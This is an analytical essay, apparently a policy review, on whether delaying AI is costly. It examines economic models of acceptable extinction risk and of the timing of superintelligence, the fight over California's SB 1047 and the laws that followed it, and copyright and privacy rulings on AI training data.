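These results weaken the commercial argument when it is about money, as with a trade group's $600 billion estimate in the fight over US state AI laws. They strengthen the argument about saving lives only if AI does something as large as halving death rates, which is far beyond anything it has done in medicine so far.

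Even the 29% is easy to misuse, because it compares adopting AI with never adopting it, whereas most rules would postpone AI by months. A society that rightly accepts a 29% risk rather than give up AI forever might still prefer to wait a year if that would lower the risk to 20%. Jones notes that delay may be best while safety work lowers the risk, and that his calculations apply once the risk can fall no further. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, added the option of pausing to Jones's framework. In August 2025 he reported that an error in his code had kept it from finding the best pauses, and that the corrected results favored pausing in some cases.

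Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. He acknowledges that many people think extinction is worse, and that anyone who does should accept less risk than his table allows.

He finds that giving more weight to future generations can justify taking more risk, contrary to the common assumption that it always favors caution. When AI brings only wealth, the acceptable risk shrinks as that weight increases, falling to zero in the limit. But it rises above 90% when AI also halves death rates, because every later generation also lives longer. This result again assumes that the alternative is never to have the technology. If society can have it a few years later at lower risk, nearly all of those later generations still benefit.

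### Irreversible harm and learning

Acemoglu and Lensman modeled how fast a technology should spread through the economy, but they did not address how fast it should be invented.

Each industry in the model uses an old, safe technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have seriously harmful uses, which the economists call a disaster. Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster will happen. If it does, some industries that have switched can't switch back. The economists suggest schools as an example of this lock-in, since schools might find it impossible to roll back chatbots even after learning that they harm students.

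The economists start with a 20% probability that a disaster is coming and assume that, if so, it takes 20 years on average to appear. Each year without a disaster is mild evidence that the technology is safe, and after 20 such years the probability has fallen to about 8%. An industry should switch to the new technology when its gain from doing so exceeds the expected loss, which depends on the current chance of disaster, the chance of being unable to switch back and the size of the damage. The industries with the least potential for harm should therefore switch first, and the others should follow as the evidence of safety grows.

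In their example, Acemoglu and Lensman assumed that a disaster would do damage worth one to five times an industry's output and would leave half of the industries that had switched to the new technology unable to switch back. The old technology grows at 2% a year. If the new one grows at 2.6%, the best path of adoption takes about 40 years to reach every industry, and if it grows at 3.8%, almost 60.

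A better technology should spread more slowly, for two reasons. A technology that brings faster growth is also more capable of harm when people misuse it, so a disaster would do more damage. Faster growth also puts more of the total benefit in the distant future, and a short delay gives up little of that. Where the damage is large, this undercuts the claim that delaying AI is worse the greater its benefits are.

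Acemoglu and Lensman also found that unregulated companies adopt the technology too fast because they bear only part of the damage. For example, a social media company might profit from AI-written disinformation that harms democracy. A tax tailored to each industry would correct this, but governments rarely know enough to set one. In the model, a cruder rule is also better than no rule. It bans the technology from the industries where it could do the most harm until people have learned enough about the danger, and lets other industries use it freely.

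The result depends on the harm being large and hard to reverse. If the damage is smaller than what the technology produces, faster growth is a reason to adopt it sooner, although gradual adoption is still best. The model also assumes that people learn about the danger at the same rate whether or not they use the technology. If they can learn only by using it, experimenting for a time in a few industries may be better than waiting. And if regulators can prevent misuse, faster adoption may be better.

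Two further assumptions limit how well the model applies to transformative AI. The new technology's growth has to stay below 4% a year, the rate at which the economists discount the future, so the example excludes explosive growth. The model also counts only output as a benefit. It leaves out any increase in lifespan from AI, and Jones's table suggests how much including that could change the result.

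Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, instead found in a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper that rules applied after harm occurs, especially liability, work better in many scenarios than restrictions imposed beforehand. This supports David Sacks's preference for lawsuits over official approval. But nobody could sue after human extinction, and a company facing claims larger than its assets has less reason to be careful than the size of the harm warrants.

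### Bostrom's two answers

Bostrom has made the best-known calculations both for and against putting safety ahead of speed. In 2003 he concluded that safety matters far more, but in 2026 he concluded that people now alive should often prefer speed, even at a high risk of death.

The earlier paper, Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003), begins like an extreme cost-of-delay argument. Bostrom estimated how many people could live around the stars of the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, if humans settled it. Even on his most conservative assumptions, each second of delay loses the potential for more than ten trillion lives.

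He then argued that this is a reason to be careful. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses only a tiny fraction of the possible lives, while extinction loses all of them. Reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years, since one percent of a billion years is ten million. In the break-even formula for people now alive, the same reduction is worth a delay of just over two and a half years if AI would avert half of all deaths.

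The enormous gap comes from the choice of whether to count people who might never exist. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that someone concerned only with existing people, or those who will exist anyway, would have to balance the risk of a catastrophe against the risk that people die of old age before the benefits arrive. Philosophers call this restriction on who counts a person-affecting view. In his 2026 paper, Bostrom works out its consequences for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans.

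He compares building it to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. Without superintelligence, people now alive have about 40 years left on average. With it, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it carries a probability x of killing everyone immediately, the launch raises life expectancy when

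(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below 97%. But that limit depends almost entirely on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%. Both limits, like Jones's cutoffs, come from comparing launching now with never launching.

Bostrom later modeled the more useful question of how long to wait. In these models, safety research lowers the risk each year, while people continue to die. If the risk starts at 20% and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best wait is about eight months. At the same rate of progress, the best wait is a little over nine years if the risk starts at 50%, and there should be no wait if it starts at 5%. The best wait is shorter when safety research is very fast, because most of the risk is soon gone, or very slow, because waiting longer removes little risk.

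The gains and losses behind the eight-month answer are nearly equal. In the first year of delay, research lowers the risk from 20% to 18%, a gain of two percentage points. During that year 2.5% of the population dies, and four-fifths of those people would have survived a launch, a loss of two percentage points.

Bostrom gives everyone a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year, so that the average remaining life comes out at 40 years. That rate is too high for short delays, because most people alive today are decades from death. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day works out to only about 0.76% of the world's population per year, so his model overstates the number of people who would die during a short delay by a factor of about three. With 0.76% in the same formula, the best wait grows from eight months to about 11 years. Eleven years is slightly too long, since the death rate of people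 now alive will rise as they age, but the corrected answer is much closer to a decade than to eight months.

### When to pause

In a more detailed model, Bostrom separates the years before anyone can build artificial general intelligence (AGI) from the time between building it and deploying it widely. AGI here means AI that roughly matches humans across most kinds of mental work. He expects safety research to go fastest just after the system exists, when researchers can study it and use it in their work, so a pause at that point would improve safety the most. If AGI is five years away and the risk starts at 50%, the best pause in his scenarios is about 16 months. He sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", because in many scenarios he would also shorten the years before AGI.

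Developers can cite the first half of that advice against rules that slow research in general. The second half is less welcome to them because it would mean holding back a finished and very valuable product. A developer with a lead over its rivals could do this alone, which Bostrom considers the least troublesome kind of pause, but he notes that such leads now amount to a few months at most.

Bostrom also modeled safety tests whose results determine when to launch. In all eight of his scenarios, tests left people better off on average. They lengthened the average wait in four scenarios and shortened it in the other four, because a system that keeps passing can be launched sooner. This is evidence for pre-release testing and against the assumption that testing always delays launch. The gains were small, from under 0.1% to 3.6%, partly because he assumed infrequent and rather insensitive tests.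 There is no gain unless the people in charge are willing to act on a bad result.

Most of Bostrom's objections to pauses concern how they might go wrong. Work could move to less scrupulous developers or to secret programs. An exemption for national security could shift AI toward the military. Computing power could accumulate during a ban and produce a sudden jump when the ban ends. A short moratorium could also become permanent. Each of these could make Δp negative. Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely they are, and he says that his analysis doesn't on its own imply any particular policy.

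Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarized the paper in his newsletter, *Import AI 445* (Clark, 2026), under a heading saying that superintelligence could save and extend lives, "so we should go for it". He added that slowing down might make sense at the very end but would be risky. His summary captures the paper's general direction, but he presents a conclusion about one moral view as general advice.

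How much risk is acceptable also depends on who is choosing. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, had already found that a risk of a few percent could be a reasonable gamble for humanity. He also found, to his concern, that people who care mainly about their own survival should accept larger risks. An aging executive who hopes to live for centuries has more reason to hurry than humanity as a whole, even if he makes no mistakes in his calculations.

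### Replies to Bostrom

The mathematician Olle Häggström responded to the paper in a blog essay, *full speed ahead*. He read the paper as mostly an argument for rushing ahead, a position he called "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

Bostrom posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, where it drew more detailed criticism and he answered objections. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, argued there that counting years of life leaves out much of what living people want, such as for their children to be happy and for the world not to end. Even a person-affecting view could include these preferences, because existing people hold them. Kulveit also predicted that people would quote the paper as a general case for acceleration and ignore its qualifications.

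Bostrom replied that concern for children favors waiting, while concern for elderly parents favors speed. This is a fair answer about family members, but it does not address the wish for humanity to continue. He accepted that such a wish would need a separate analysis, which the paper does not include.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected to the moral starting assumption, calling indifference to everyone not yet alive "deeply sociopathic" as a basis for public decisions. He said this assumption determines the answer before any modeling begins. He argued that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled humanity's survival on slim chances of immortality.

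Others defended the approach. One commenter cited survey research in which people, when asked directly, did not rate extinction as uniquely bad. Bostrom pointed out that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on distant generations. Habryka answered that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether there are any. That seems right, and given the figures in *Astronomical Waste*, even a very small weight on future people would reverse the conclusion.

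Bostrom said that he does not think the person-affecting view is correct all things considered, and that he would give it some weight alongside other views. His numbers therefore follow from only one part of a moral outlook, and anyone who cites them against a safety rule needs to explain why the other parts should not count.

Other readers of the LessWrong version said that a failed launch could leave people in conditions worse than death, such as permanent servitude, which would lower the acceptable risk. Another noted that many people, religious or otherwise, do not want to live for centuries, so they would be taking the risk for a benefit they do not value.

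The strongest practical objection was that superintelligence may not be the only route to longer life, since medical research might slow aging on its own or with the help of narrower AI. Bostrom treats this possibility as a side case, but he did calculate its effect. If death rates had already fallen to the level he expects from superintelligence, and AGI were ready now with a 50% risk, the best pause would grow from 16 months to more than six years. With a lower discount rate, it would be almost 15 years. He agreed in the discussion that progress in longevity medicine would justify waiting longer. If people could become safe from both early death and the collapse of civilization, he wrote, even someone concerned only with existing people should favor a much slower and more cautious pace of AI development.

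## California's safety bill SB 1047

California's SB 1047 was an actual bill, unlike the hypothetical rules that Jones and Bostrom used in their calculations. Companies, investors and members of Congress wrote letters about the damage they expected from it. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill in February 2024. The Senate passed it 32 to 1 in May. The Assembly passed an amended version 48 to 16 on August 28, and the Senate approved the amendments 30 to 9 the next day. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29.

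### What the bill required

The bill covered a model only if training it took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost over $100 million. It also covered fine-tuned versions of such a model if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, Wiener (2024) wrote in July that nobody had yet released a model trained with that much computing, so the bill's duties would have begun with the next generation.

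Under the bill, before training a model, a developer had to write a safety and security protocol, protect the model against theft and build in the ability to shut it down completely. The developer also had to publish the protocol but could redact parts. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause or enable "critical harms". These were mainly harms from weapons of mass destruction, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks or from crimes by the model itself. The bill prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked each developer's compliance every year.

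The bill did not require developers to get a license. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, and up to 30% for a repeat offense. The attorney general could also ask a court to stop a violation before anyone was hurt, and the August amendments kept that power. Wiener understated this power when he told investors that the attorney general could sue only after a catastrophe.

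The bill also protected employees who reported dangers. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, gave an example in The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). He said that in 2022 Microsoft gave an early OpenAI model to a few thousand users in India without the approval that safety procedures required. He said the bill would have prevented this or led an employee to report it promptly. Meta, Microsoft and Google wrote long letters about the bill but said little about these protections.

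### Delay and the race with China

Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told Wiener that it managed investments in nearly 100 AI companies and that the bill would hinder innovation. OpenAI (2024) predicted that it would "slow the pace of innovation". Neither firm estimated by how much. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), which asked for a veto, cited an estimate that AI could add $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year to the economy. That is $50 billion to $85 billion a week, but delaying one company's next model by a week would cost far less, because people would keep using existing ones.

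Testing alone would probably have caused little delay, because the largest developers had already promised the White House, and governments at a summit in Seoul, that they would test for these dangers. OpenAI's letter described its federal commitments as reinforcing "our existing practices". The ban on unreasonably risky releases could have held a model back much longer, but only where a delay would prevent the most harm.

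The *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), from the technology trade association NetChoice and its allies, called the harms from AI "theoretical" and the bill's damage to California's economy "all too real". Nobody had used an AI model to cause mass casualties, but that was weak evidence about the models the bill covered, which were all more powerful than any yet released. Andreessen Horowitz added that making a bioweapon is already a crime, much as Andreessen had argued in 2023. But criminal law punishes the attacker and gives the developer little reason to make the attack harder.

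The race argument appeared in most of the letters. Andreessen Horowitz wrote that Chinese companies were catching up fast, which made this "the worst time" for new burdens. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the AI company Databricks, told The Markup that if the bill passed, foreign open models, probably Chinese, would overtake American ones within a year.

OpenAI used the race mainly to argue that Washington should regulate frontier models and that states should keep to matters such as deepfakes and bias in hiring. Wiener replied that the company "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He was nearly right, since OpenAI objected to state agencies handling weapons risks but not to the safety duties. OpenAI's case for federal regulation would have been stronger if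 Congress had been close to acting. In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), Wiener pointed out that Congress had passed no major technology law since the days of floppy disks, apart from a ban on TikTok. He also noted that Sam Altman had recommended licensing, which is stricter than anything in the bill.

### Firms leaving California

OpenAI wrote that the bill would lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. It quoted Zoe Lofgren, a Californian and the senior Democrat on the House science committee, who saw "a real risk" that companies would incorporate elsewhere or not release their models in California. According to The Markup, Google wrote that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI. Meta gave a similar warning, according to a Reuters report in ThePrint.

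Wiener answered that developers could not avoid the bill by leaving California, because it applied to any developer doing business in the state, wherever it had its headquarters. Andreessen Horowitz replied that the bill did not say this, and that courts usually presume a state law applies only within the state. If the firm was right, legislators could have fixed the problem by adding a sentence to the bill.

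The firm also offered evidence that companies do leave. Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Tesla had moved their headquarters to Texas, and Apple and Meta had recently said they would withhold AI products from the European Union because of its regulations. The European example is more relevant because it concerns AI products rather than taxes or office rents, but Apple was responding to a competition law for large platforms. Wiener countered with California's 2018 privacy law, which opponents had also predicted would drive technology companies out. California had remained the center of the industry. This is better evidence than a general warning, though a privacy law and a ban on risky releases impose different burdens.

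### Open models

Meta, which had released its Llama models for anyone to download and modify, argued that developers would stop releasing such open models if they were responsible for everything others did with them. Mozilla (2024), writing with the open-model groups EleutherAI and Hugging Face, supported the bill's goals but asked for changes to protect open-source work. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor and former chief AI scientist at Google Cloud, argued in Fortune that no developer can predict every use of its model and that the bill would also hurt university research, which relies on open models.

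Wiener replied that the shutdown duty ended once a model left its developer's possession, and he amended the bill to make this clear. This answered only part of the objection, because the developer still had to take reasonable care that modified copies would not cause critical harm, unless someone else had spent more than $10 million modifying them. A company that has published a model cannot watch for misuse or withdraw the model, as it could if it ran the model only on its own computers.

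The opponents' strongest objection concerned open models, because the bill would have been harder for their developers to satisfy. But that difficulty comes from the risk of releasing a model openly, since anyone can remove its safeguards and the developer can't recall it. If a model can help build a weapon, the extra burden is justified. If it can't, the developer should be able to show that the risk is reasonable.

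### Whether developers could comply

Meta told Wiener that he was "creating a mandate to meet standards that don't exist", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Andreessen Horowitz complained that developers had to give "reasonable assurance" of safety without knowing what that meant. Wiener cited draft guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, and argued that legislators who wait for complete standards will never pass anything.

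The startup investor Y Combinator circulated a letter, signed by more than 130 founders, claiming that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse". The bill did require developers to certify their safety assessments under penalty of perjury, but perjury means knowingly lying, so the claim was false. Andreessen Horowitz made a better complaint. It argued that executives would have to swear to estimates of unlikely dangers, and that their lawyers would tell them to list every conceivable one, making the certificates less informative.

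Wiener accepted several of these objections. On August 15 he removed the perjury penalty, dropped the Frontier Model Division, a proposed state agency, and changed "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care", a familiar standard in injury law. Four days later, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) wrote to the Assembly's speaker that the bill was clearer and more flexible but still had "substantial problems". The workability argument therefore did more to improve the text than the warnings about China or lost growth.

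### Anthropic's letter

On August 21, the day OpenAI announced its opposition, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but added, "we are not certain of this". Dario Amodei, who signed the letter, described the amended bill as about halfway between the original and the version Anthropic had asked for.

Anthropic thought the bill's main benefit was that it would make companies adopt safety protocols and tell the truth about them. Some developers had no such protocol, and nothing stopped the others from misleading the public about their test results. Anthropic also liked that the bill tied liability to the quality of a company's protocol, which would reward effective precautions without prescribing them. But it worried that auditors would have to apply a standard as vague as "reasonable care", and that the attorney general might go to court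 too early. It considered the deadlines for reporting incidents too short and the whistleblower protections open to abuse.

Anthropic would have had to obey the bill, so its judgment that the burden was "feasible" is better evidence than an investor's prediction. However, Anthropic already had a protocol and stood to gain if its rivals had to bear the same expense, so its judgment was not neutral. Still, OpenAI and Google had similar protocols, so the bill would not have put them at much of a disadvantage.

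### The veto

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly that the bill focused on the largest and most expensive models. Smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, he wrote, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also criticized the bill for ignoring whether a system was making critical decisions or handling sensitive data, and for applying strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model.

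Newsom mentioned the risk of "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement", but he did not base the veto on China or on companies leaving. He rejected two of the opponents' arguments, writing "I disagree" to those who said that there was no problem to solve or that California had no role in addressing national security risks. The second argument was central to OpenAI's case. Newsom also wrote that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

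Taken at face value, Newsom's main reason for the veto implied that a law should cover more models, whereas Andreessen Horowitz had complained that the bill would cover too many. On the day of the veto, he announced that experts would help the state develop its approach (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024). Li, who had opposed the bill, was one of the resulting working group's three leaders. The group's June 2025 report recommended transparency, incident reporting and independent evaluation.

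### The laws that followed

Newsom signed SB 53, Wiener's second attempt, on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto. It took effect in January 2026. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on December 19, 2025, after legislators agreed to amend it. The amended version is due to take effect on January 1, 2027.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as agreed |
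|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations |
| Companies covered | Any size | Most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Above $500 million in revenue |
| Safety plan | Required and public | Required and public | Required, public and "in detail" |
| Ban on releasing unreasonably risky models | Yes | No | No |
| Shutdown ability | Required | Not required | Not required |
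| Yearly outside audit | Required from 2026 | Not required | Not required |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

SB 53 dropped SB 1047's ban, shutdown duty and audits. It kept CalCompute, the earlier bill's plan for a public computing cluster, and a narrower form of whistleblower protection that leaves out contractors. Anthropic supported SB 53, but business groups still resisted it. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, and the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations said they would oppose it unless legislators changed it, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

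In June 2025, New York's legislature had passed a bill closer to SB 1047, with a ban on releases that posed an unreasonable risk and penalties of up to $30 million. Technology companies lobbied against it, and Hochul first proposed replacing nearly all of it with California's text. Legislators gave up the ban and the large penalties but kept the faster reporting and won a new state office to enforce the law. OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support for the result. OpenAI's support is hard to reconcile with its 2024 argument against state regulation of weapons risks, since New York's law deals with the same risks. A political committee with money from Andreessen Horowitz later campaigned against Alex Bores, one of the law's sponsors.

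On September 9, 2026, Newsom signed two laws that partly return to audits. SB 813 has a state agency approve independent organizations that evaluate AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors, who must be independent of the companies they assess. These laws set standards for auditors, while SB 1047 would have required every covered developer to hire one.

### The forecasts and what happened

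Opponents said that SB 1047's shutdown duty, liability and controls on release would drive companies out of California. SB 53 contains none of these provisions, New York's law is not yet in force, and California has until 2028 to set the criteria for approving evaluators. Even if no company leaves because of these weaker laws, some might have left because of SB 1047, so the opponents' forecast would remain untested.

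OpenAI and Anthropic are still based in San Francisco, and both released several frontier models in 2026, so SB 53 has not stopped frontier development in California. A smaller effect would be harder to see. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, 32 of the 50 companies on Forbes's list of leading AI firms were in California, according to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). A fall in that number would suggest that firms were leaving, though firms also move for cheaper housing and lower taxes.

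Stoica's forecast shows how misleading such comparisons can be. Chinese companies did overtake American ones in open models by late 2026, even though the bill failed. If Newsom had signed it, many people would have cited the Chinese lead as proof that the bill had done damage.

### The weakness of the compute threshold

Critics disagreed about whether the threshold of 10^26 operations would cover too many models or too few. Andreessen Horowitz called it "a virtual certainty" that the bill's thresholds would soon cover many startups, because the computing used to train models was growing about fourfold a year. Newsom worried that the bill would miss dangerous models. So far, Newsom's criticism has held up better. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic wrote in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations. If a leading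 developer can advance the frontier below the threshold, few startups are likely to cross it.

SB 1047 would not have covered those Claude models. They are also exempt from SB 53's requirement to publish a report with each new frontier model, if Kaplan counted operations as the law does, including fine-tuning. Newsom had smaller, specialized models in mind. These are general models that needed less computing than legislators expected, but the computing threshold excludes both kinds. Wiener defended the threshold in 2024 by noting that developers had tested the models below it for highly hazardous capabilities. That was sound evidence about the models of 2024, but better training methods have since made it obsolete.

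A compute threshold still has practical advantages. Developers can estimate how much computing a model will need before training begins, but nobody can test its abilities until it exists. Newsom's alternative, judging systems by where they are deployed, suits software that screens job applicants but works less well for a general model that could help someone plan a biological attack from an ordinary laptop.

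Any fixed number will become outdated, so it matters who can change it. SB 1047 gave that power to a state body, and Andreessen Horowitz objected to the body's "unchecked discretion". An early version of SB 53 gave that power to the attorney general, but legislators removed that provision to satisfy opponents. Under the final law, the California Department of Technology can only recommend a new definition, and the legislature would have to pass another bill to adopt it. The department's first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027.

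## Copyright and privacy rules on training data

Developers build AI systems from other people's text, images and records, and copyright and privacy laws limit what they may use. Companies have opposed these limits with much the same claims about progress and China that they made against SB 1047. SB 1047 never took effect, but a privacy regulator and several judges have ruled on data that companies had already used.

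### The Royal Free's patient records

In 2015 the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, began sharing patient records with DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google. DeepMind was developing Streams, an app that warns doctors when a patient's kidneys suddenly start to fail. The trust provided about 1.6 million patients' records to test the app. In July 2017 Britain's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, ruled that the trust had broken the Data Protection Act (*Royal Free*, 2017).

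Elizabeth Denham, the Information Commissioner, accepted that such data could greatly improve care. But IBTimes UK's *Did Google and NHS break UK privacy law?* quotes her as saying that innovation does not need to involve "the erosion of fundamental privacy rights". She added that the Act was "not a barrier to innovation".

The details of the case support her. She called the failings avoidable, according to The Irish Times' *UK health authority broke law in giving patient data to Google DeepMind*. The trust had not told patients about the testing or shown that it had a valid legal basis for it. It also had not shown that the test needed as many as 1.6 million records, according to Inside Privacy's *UK hospital DeepMind trial failed to comply with UK data protection law*. The trust could have fixed all of this without giving up the app. The ICO let the trial continue and asked the trust to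 sign a commitment to make changes. It imposed no fine. In *ICO investigation into the Royal Free's use of patient data* (2017), A&O Shearman doubted that the case would have met the legal test for one, which required a failure likely to cause substantial damage or distress.

The case is weaker evidence about training, because Streams applied a fixed National Health Service formula to blood tests and did not learn from the records. A model that learned to predict kidney failure would need many more records than a safety test does, because only a small share of patients develop the condition. Limiting the number of records could make such a model's predictions worse, and the hospital would have to justify the larger number instead of reducing it.

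### Why models need so much data

Language models need far more data than a hospital app. Judge Vince Chhabria of the US District Court for the Northern District of California described how they learn in his ruling in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025). Training removes a word from a passage, has the model predict it, and adjusts the model according to whether the prediction was right. The process repeats billions or trillions of times with different text.

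The variety of training data matters as well as the quantity. If the Golden Gate Bridge were the only bridge in an image model's training data, Chhabria wrote, the model would probably draw every bridge as an orange-red suspension bridge. A model trained only on social media posts would be poor at writing code. Books are especially useful because they are well written and stay consistent over hundreds of pages, which helps a model handle long texts. About two-thirds of the data for Meta's first two Llama models came from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, but Meta's engineers repeatedly asked for more books.

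Copyright law applies because a developer has to copy a work to train on it. Privacy law applies when the data identify people. In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation covers such data whether they come from a hospital file or a web page. Neither kind of law limits how capable a model may be. Their effect on AI's benefits depends on what other data developers can use and how much permission costs.

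### OpenAI's two submissions

OpenAI (2024) told a House of Lords committee, in evidence dated December 5, 2023, that it would be "impossible to train today's leading AI models without using copyrighted materials". It pointed out that copyright covers almost everything people write or draw, including blog posts, forum posts and scraps of code. It wrote that a model trained only on books and drawings more than a century old might be an interesting experiment but would not meet people's needs.

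This was probably true of the leading models. In June 2025 the open-model group EleutherAI and its partners released models trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. They performed about as well as Meta's small Llama models from 2023. That is better than OpenAI's comparison with century-old books suggests, but well behind the best models of 2025.

However, OpenAI had shown only that it needed copyrighted works, not that it needed them for free. In the same answer, it listed licensed material as one of its three main sources of data and mentioned a deal with the Associated Press. OpenAI also argued separately that copyright law does not forbid training. If that is right, OpenAI owes nothing even for data it could do without. If it is wrong, OpenAI's need for the data is a reason for legislators to change the law, but it doesn't change what the law requires now.

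Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice president for global affairs, made both the legal argument and the argument from AI's importance in a submission to the White House on March 13, 2025. He asked the administration, which was preparing an AI Action Plan, to protect what he called the "freedom to learn". On the law, he argued that OpenAI's models extract patterns from works without reproducing them for the public, so training creates something new and leaves the value of the originals intact, two claims that a court can test.

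Lehane also argued that Chinese developers would use copyrighted data whatever the law said, and that if American companies lacked fair use, "the race for AI is effectively over". His claim about Chinese developers is plausible, and a rule that binds only American companies does put them at some disadvantage. But he treats losing fair use as losing the data, when companies could also pay for it. He gave no estimate of how much worse American models would be or how much licences would cost. He also asked for more access to government data, which he thought would be especially important if copyright rules tightened. That access would help only if American companies could still compete, so the request is inconsistent with his claim that the race would be over.

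In its public summary of the submission, OpenAI (2025) defended its copyright proposal on the grounds of American leadership and national security, without mentioning fair use. In the full submission, OpenAI also asked for federal law to override state rules on frontier models. The Action Plan, published in July 2025, contained no copyright policy, although President Trump said at its launch that AI companies could not be expected to pay for every article and book.

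### What fair use asks

Fair use is a doctrine in US law that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Judges weigh four factors:

1. **The purpose of the copying.** A use is more likely to be fair if it is noncommercial or "transformative", which in copyright law means that it adds something new or serves a different purpose. The term has nothing to do with transformative AI.
2. **The nature of the work.** Novels get more protection than factual writing.
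3. **The amount copied**, compared with the whole work.
4. **The effect on the market for the original.** The Supreme Court has called this the most important factor.

The statutory fair use factors do not include a technology's value to the economy. Courts may consider public benefits, but Judge Chhabria wrote that the most relevant ones concern the creation of new expression. He therefore gave little weight to the ability of Meta's model to help someone with their taxes.

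### Two rulings in June 2025

On June 23, 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a suit by three authors. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* explains that he considered model training separately from Anthropic's permanent library of pirated books. He found the training to be fair use and compared any competition from the resulting model to competition from teaching schoolchildren to write well. He also accepted Anthropic's buying and scanning of printed books, but he did not excuse the library, which held more than seven million pirated copies.

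Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated books, or about $3,000 for each of some 480,000 books. *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) reports that the court approved the settlement in July 2026. The money compensates authors for past piracy and does not license future training, so it isn't a market price for training data. But the settlement does show that a developer can survive a payment of this size. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $5 billion a year in August 2025, just before the deal, so it agreed to pay nearly a third of a year's revenue. By the following February, its revenue was running at $14 billion a year.

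Chhabria ruled on *Kadrey v. Meta* two days after Alsup. Thirteen authors had sued over at least 666 copies of their books that Meta downloaded from "shadow libraries", websites that offer pirated books for free. He ruled for Meta because the authors presented no meaningful evidence that its models would hurt their sales. Even with prompts designed to extract the text, experts could get the models to reproduce no more than about 50 words of any of the books.

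MBHB's *Copywrong* notes that the judges differed most over market harm. Chhabria rejected the comparison with schoolchildren because one person using a model can produce countless competing books with very little effort. He expected authors with better evidence to often win, and he thought little-known biographies and typical romance novels were more at risk than famous works.

He also answered the argument from importance more directly than any other judge. Meta had argued that requiring payment would harm the public interest, which he took to mean that such a ruling would halt the technology. He called this "nonsense" and said it didn't pass "the straight face test". A developer that loses on fair use can usually buy a licence and continue. Meta expected generative AI to bring in between $460 billion and $1.4 trillion over ten years. He reasoned that if books were as valuable for training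 as Meta claimed, developers would find a way to pay for them, and that if they chose public-domain books instead, they must not have much need for copyrighted ones.

Chhabria accepted that companies might "move somewhat more slowly or make somewhat less money". This is a mild version of the argument that regulation does harm by delaying AI, though he did not try to measure the delay. His remarks did not decide the case, since Meta won. But they are persuasive about future training, where a developer can choose its data and negotiate a price before training.

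These arguments are less convincing about models that already exist. US law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each willfully infringed work. For the 480,000 books in the Anthropic settlement, the maximum would have been $72 billion, far more than the company could have paid. A court can also order infringers to destroy their copies. Developers therefore had good reason to fear ruin from past copying, though they took that risk when they copied without permission.

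Chhabria was more open to the uses that people most often cite as benefits of AI. He suggested that training on copyrighted books for a nonprofit purpose such as medical research might be fair use even if it did some harm to the market for those books. If other judges agree, a ruling against a commercial chatbot would not necessarily delay a university laboratory looking for a cancer drug.

### The first appeal

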